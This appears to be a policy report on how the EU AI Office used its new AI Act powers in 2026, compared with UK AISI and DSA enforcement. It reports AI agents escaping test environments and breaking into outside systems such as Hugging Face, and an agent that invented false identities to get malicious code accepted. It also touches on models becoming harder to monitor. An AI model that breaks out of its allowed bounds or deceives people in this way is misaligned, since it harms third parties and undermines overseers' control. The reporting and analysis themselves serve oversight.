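| September | Tester's access to GPT-6 Astra; none to Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra after release, probably as a defender | Available, no known use |
| October to early December | Tester's access to Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra | No known change | Available, no known use |

ENISA's entry for September is uncertain. The Commission said the agency was "testing" Mythos 5, which could mean that it was evaluating the model's abilities as well as searching for flaws in European systems. The months of argument about the scope of access may have led to broader access than Glasswing membership. In either case, Anthropic agreed to the access.

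Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the Commission, which includes the AI Office, had only requested information from developers. As of early December, there was no public evidence that it had ordered an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

### What the law added

Events up to August favour the British approach. UK AISI had Mythos Preview before its announcement, while the European Union, which has the most detailed AI law in the world, spent five months asking for access. Until 2 August the Commission had no enforceable powers under that law, and it still has few before a model is released, which is when UK AISI does its most useful work.

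The British lead may owe more to technical capacity than to goodwill. The Decoder argued that Europe lacked a body able to deal with developers as a technical equal, whereas UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. Anthropic was willing to deal with Brussels to some extent, since it had signed the EU's code of practice. If the EU's AI Safety unit had been as strong as the British institute in April, Anthropic might have given it Mythos Preview without being legally required to.

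Supporters of the law can point out that ENISA had waited since the end of May and received Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers began. Regnier had threatened a formal demand in May, and a company that expects one has a reason to settle first on terms it prefers.

The timing suggests that the pressure produced the agreement, but it is weak evidence. The Commission has not said whether it did, and Washington's gradual relaxation of its restrictions is another possible cause. OpenAI also offered the Commission a model almost three months before anyone could have compelled it to, which counts against the legal explanation. A company that wants European customers can evidently offer access informally before the law can require it.

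The best argument against relying on developers' goodwill is that the British lost access in September. As far as anyone has said publicly, UK AISI had done nothing to lose Anthropic's trust. It received no explanation, and it could not demand one or appeal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the institute has been highly effective but warn that its way of working is under threat because it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. In September it also depended on the consent of the White House. Britain regained access through a minister's lobbying and, by his own account, a royal summit, but the institute can't invoke either one next time.

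### Could a legal right have overcome the American restrictions?

Whether a right like Article 92 would have helped depends on what Washington does and where the model is on sale.

The Commission's legal power to demand access to models would have helped least with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to organisations in the United States, so it was probably not on the EU market, and the Commission had little basis for demanding it. The AI Act's harshest sanction is to remove a model from Europe, which does not deter a company that has not released the model there. When the US government keeps a model in the country, the model is also largely outside the reach of European law. A similar British law would have had the same gap unless it covered models not sold in Britain, and it would then be very hard to enforce against an American company.

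A legal right would be more useful against an informal request. If Anthropic sold a model in Europe and the White House asked it to keep the Commission's testers out, the company could answer that European law required it to let them in and that refusing them could cost it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. UK AISI could not give Anthropic that excuse in September. The excuse would make obeying the White House riskier, but it might not be enough, since Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the US government could take its models off the market.

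A company cannot obey both a binding American order and a European law that contradicts it. If the June controls had still been in force in August, Anthropic would have broken American law by giving Commission officials access to Mythos 5, even on servers in the United States, because the controls applied to foreign citizens wherever they were. The Commission could have fined the company or kept the model out of Europe, but neither would have let it test the model.

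A narrower order would be harder to deal with. Washington could let companies sell a model's public version in Europe but forbid foreigners to use the version without safeguards, which testers need most. The Commission would then have a clear legal right to access that the provider was not allowed to give. It would probably have to choose between accepting a weaker test and restricting a product that European firms were already using. The threat of restriction might persuade Washington to exempt official testers, because American companies would otherwise lose sales, but that would be a negotiation between governments, with the AI Act as leverage.

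Some European ministers seem to have reached a similar view. At a meeting of EU digital ministers on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called for the EU to speak with one voice and push for an international agreement on controlling AI. His French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety concerned some regions of the world but not Europe (Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*). Such an agreement would need American consent to provide access to the strongest models, as the British one did.

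## The first use of the AI Office's powers

From 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information from model providers, examine their models, order changes and impose fines. Over the next four months it publicly used only its power to demand information. It questioned more than 30 companies in August, and in November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of tests.

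Campaigners had wanted firmer action from the start. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

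### The August requests

The Commission asked about security and copyright. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions had gone to some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August). She wanted to know how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. In October she added that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

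Companies that have signed the code of practice should already have covered much of this in the safety frameworks and Model Reports they send to the AI Office. The Office may have found those documents not detailed enough, or it may have written to companies that had not sent them. Virkkunen said only that the Office left some providers out of the request because it had been in close dialogue with them for months.

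The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These cases are much easier for a small office to handle because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

Accounts of the August requests conflict on three points.

The AI Office most likely sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which also describes the letters' title and contents. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had reported the requests by 26 August. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th, according to Boursorama's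 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, which probably explains Mondaq's date. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September.

More than 30 companies received requests about copyright. Some reports, such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), give that figure for the requests as a whole, which makes it look as if 30 developers had to explain their security. Euractiv, which had interviewed Virkkunen, and Mondaq both apply the figure to the copyright requests. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so the exact number of companies that had to answer the security questions is not publicly known.

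The companies also had a legal duty to reply, although the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Simple requests are voluntary for AI systems, such as chatbots, but not for models. Article 91, as published by the European Commission, states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Before August, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that such requests "will become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reported.

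Article 101 does not require the Commission to send a second request before it fines a company, although Euractiv wrote that a company would risk a fine only if it ignored one. The Commission may well send a reminder first. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after asking Microsoft in March 2024 about the risks of AI features in its search engine Bing. Microsoft did not reply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*. In May the Commission sent a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline, which it announced in *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

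No company tested the point in 2026. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied and that the Office was analysing their answers.

### Questions about escaped models

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission during tests.

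The Commission's tone hardened in the autumn. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said in September that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists its subjects as loss of control, the monitoring of models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build better AI systems.

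Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that both companies had volunteered documents, and that the Office sent formal requests after finding these insufficient. Constantin relays this claim but could not verify the report independently. "Investigating" probably overstates what had happened. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August questions. In November she still spoke of opening investigations as a possible later step.

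The Office sent its next questions on Friday 6 November, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic by name. Virkkunen disclosed them to four Portuguese journalists during a visit to Lisbon the following week. Combining the account in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* with the spokesperson's summary in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked:

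- how many incidents had happened, and what kind had affected the EU;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission did not have complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

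This exposes a weakness in the code of practice, whose reporting deadlines start only when a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. A company that does not notice an escape therefore breaches no deadline, although the Office could still ask whether its monitoring was good enough.

At least one incident was not reported at all. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had admitted that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for software developers. The Office also runs a whistleblower channel, which may help it hear of such cases from employees before journalists do.

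### Does the AI Act cover an escape during testing?

The November questions are harder to enforce than the August ones because the incidents happened during tests. The AI Act exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. If the exemption covers these incidents, OpenAI had no legal duty to report the May incident.

The Commission has given at least three versions of its view:

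| Who spoke for the Commission | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Statement to Tech Policy Press, September | To a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" |
| Spokesman Thomas Regnier, October | From the testing phase, if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market |
| Unnamed official, October | Not during testing, but once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case |

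Soares reports the September statement. Regnier's statement comes from an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and the official's comes from Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under the September statement, the Office could check how securely a company tests its models before anything goes wrong, whereas under the official's it would have to wait until a model had escaped.

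Critics think even the narrower version goes too far. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, argued that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

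The Commission's best textual argument is the exception for real-world testing. An agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world, even though its developer meant to keep it in a simulation. Critics can answer that the exception seems to concern planned trials, not accidents. They can also argue that removing the exemption would not be enough, because the duties to assess risks and report incidents apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market.

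The Commission's position has some support in the Act, which imposes at least one duty before release. A company must tell the Commission when it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the legislators evidently did not mean to keep the regulator out entirely until release. OpenAI and Anthropic are also already providers of other models. The hardest part of the question is whether that makes them responsible under the Act for a model they have not released, and the text does not clearly answer it.

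The exemption for work before release may cover some incidents and not others. If a model that escaped from a test was already on sale in the EU, the exemption should not protect its developer. The Commission has asked which models caused the incidents, and the answer could determine how strong its case is.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code of practice, which commits them to report serious incidents and reassess risks afterwards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that the Office check whether they had kept those commitments. Such a check lets officials ask about tests without first winning the argument over the exemption. It would be less useful for imposing a fine, because breaching the voluntary code is not by itself a breach of the Act.

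Even if the Act applies, its harshest measures are poorly suited to these cases, because banning a model from the European market does little if it is not on sale there. Pandit pointed out that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He wanted regulators to specify what else they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

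Victims may have other remedies under the EU's laws on cybersecurity, data protection and product liability. Gori noted that a manufacturer can defend itself under the Product Liability Directive by arguing that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. It is unclear whether a developer could use this argument simply because it did not want its agent to escape. The EU shelved separate planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable.

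Only the EU's courts can settle the dispute over testing, and they will do so only if the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it. As long as companies keep answering its questions, the Commission can act on its own reading of the law.

### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent for how the Office might behave. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

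The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, which is quick. It had not announced formal proceedings against anyone by early December, but four months is too short to call it slower than the officials who investigated X. Fines would have been surprising this early.

Other differences between the two laws complicate the comparison. The AI Office had already spent a year talking to model providers, so it should have known where to look. But the platform team was larger and, as Christoph notes, had experience from competition cases. Its early cases were also easier to investigate from outside. Anybody with an account can look for deceptive design on a website, but checking whether a developer's test environment is secure requires the developer's records or access to its systems.

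The Commission was more open about its requests to platforms. In January 2024 it named all 17 companies to which it had sent requests for information, including AliExpress and Zalando, according to Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). In August 2026 it named none of the 30 or more AI companies and did not say which countries they came from. It may have wanted to avoid implying that a request is an accusation, which is reasonable when a company was merely late with a form. But Christoph argues that platforms took their duties more seriously when they saw the Commission question their competitors and publish its preliminary findings. AI companies could see much less of this until November, when the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic.

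As of early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation, order, binding commitment or fine. In October, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* had also reported no finding of infringement and no sanction. An evaluation could in theory be under way unannounced, because the procedural regulation, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission use its powers over models before it opens formal proceedings.

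The AI Office could also now have grounds for an evaluation. Article 92 allows one when the answers to a formal request are not enough to assess compliance. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly volunteered earlier would not have met that condition because they did not answer a formal request, but inadequate answers to the August or November questions would.

### What the public learned

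During the same months, the British institute, UK AISI, told the public far more about what models had done. In August it reported on agents that went beyond what its testers had allowed. It published a review of a Mythos 5 test with Anthropic in October and released scores for two of OpenAI's strongest models on 1 December. The published details included how long an attack took and what it cost. Diário de Notícias reported, from Anthropic's account of the summer's tests, that an agent invented false identities to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code.

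The Commission disclosed the subjects of its questions, the approximate number of companies that received them and, eventually, the names of two of those companies. Regnier told AFP that the rules were working because they had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details. In mid-November the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society. The AI Board heard a similar review two days later. Uuk's newsletter describes the meetings but gives no figures from either review.

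Some of this secrecy comes with being a regulator. The procedural regulation protects business secrets in the documents the Commission collects for a case, and officials who publicised suspicions too early could weaken the case in court. Neither reason would prevent the Commission from publishing totals, such as the number of escapes companies reported or the share that affected the EU.

Such totals would be valuable because UK AISI can describe the tests it runs but cannot make developers count the incidents in their own laboratories. The Commission asked for that count on 6 November, and no answer was public a month later.

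### Demands for more, and reasons to wait

In November three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyber-attack abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European computers after their developers lost control of them.

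According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers tell it, for example about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed. Uuk, whose employer campaigns on AI risk, had written in September that information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

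The demand for verification is the strongest. Virkkunen's remark about the press shows that the Office cannot rely on companies to tell it everything, and her remark about unaware companies shows that even honest reports may not be enough. Since then, the Office has at least begun to discuss placing outside evaluators inside developers. The demand for market removal is less convincing for incidents in testing, because that measure is poorly suited to a model that is not on sale.

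The Commission also has serious reasons for caution. If it fined a company over an escape and a court then ruled that the exemption applied, the Commission would lose its main claim to supervise testing. Early penalties could also discourage reporting, because Anthropic disclosed its own cases and other developers would notice if it were fined first. The Office's small staff is another reason to choose cases carefully.

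Political consequences matter too. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". An EU official acknowledged to AFP that Europe might again have trouble getting access to new American models. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, Brussels also renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections. A large penalty against OpenAI could hinder those talks, although Trump's weaker position might also reduce the political risk of imposing one. The Google fine shows that the Commission can act against an American company despite such threats.

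These arguments justify waiting for the answers to the November questions before ordering an evaluation or imposing a fine over the escapes. They are much weaker for the copyright requests. A company that still has not published a summary of its training data cannot claim a testing exemption, the facts are public, and the duty has applied to new models since August 2025. A fine for this failure would not make models safer, but it would show the other recipients that the Commission is willing to do more than ask questions.
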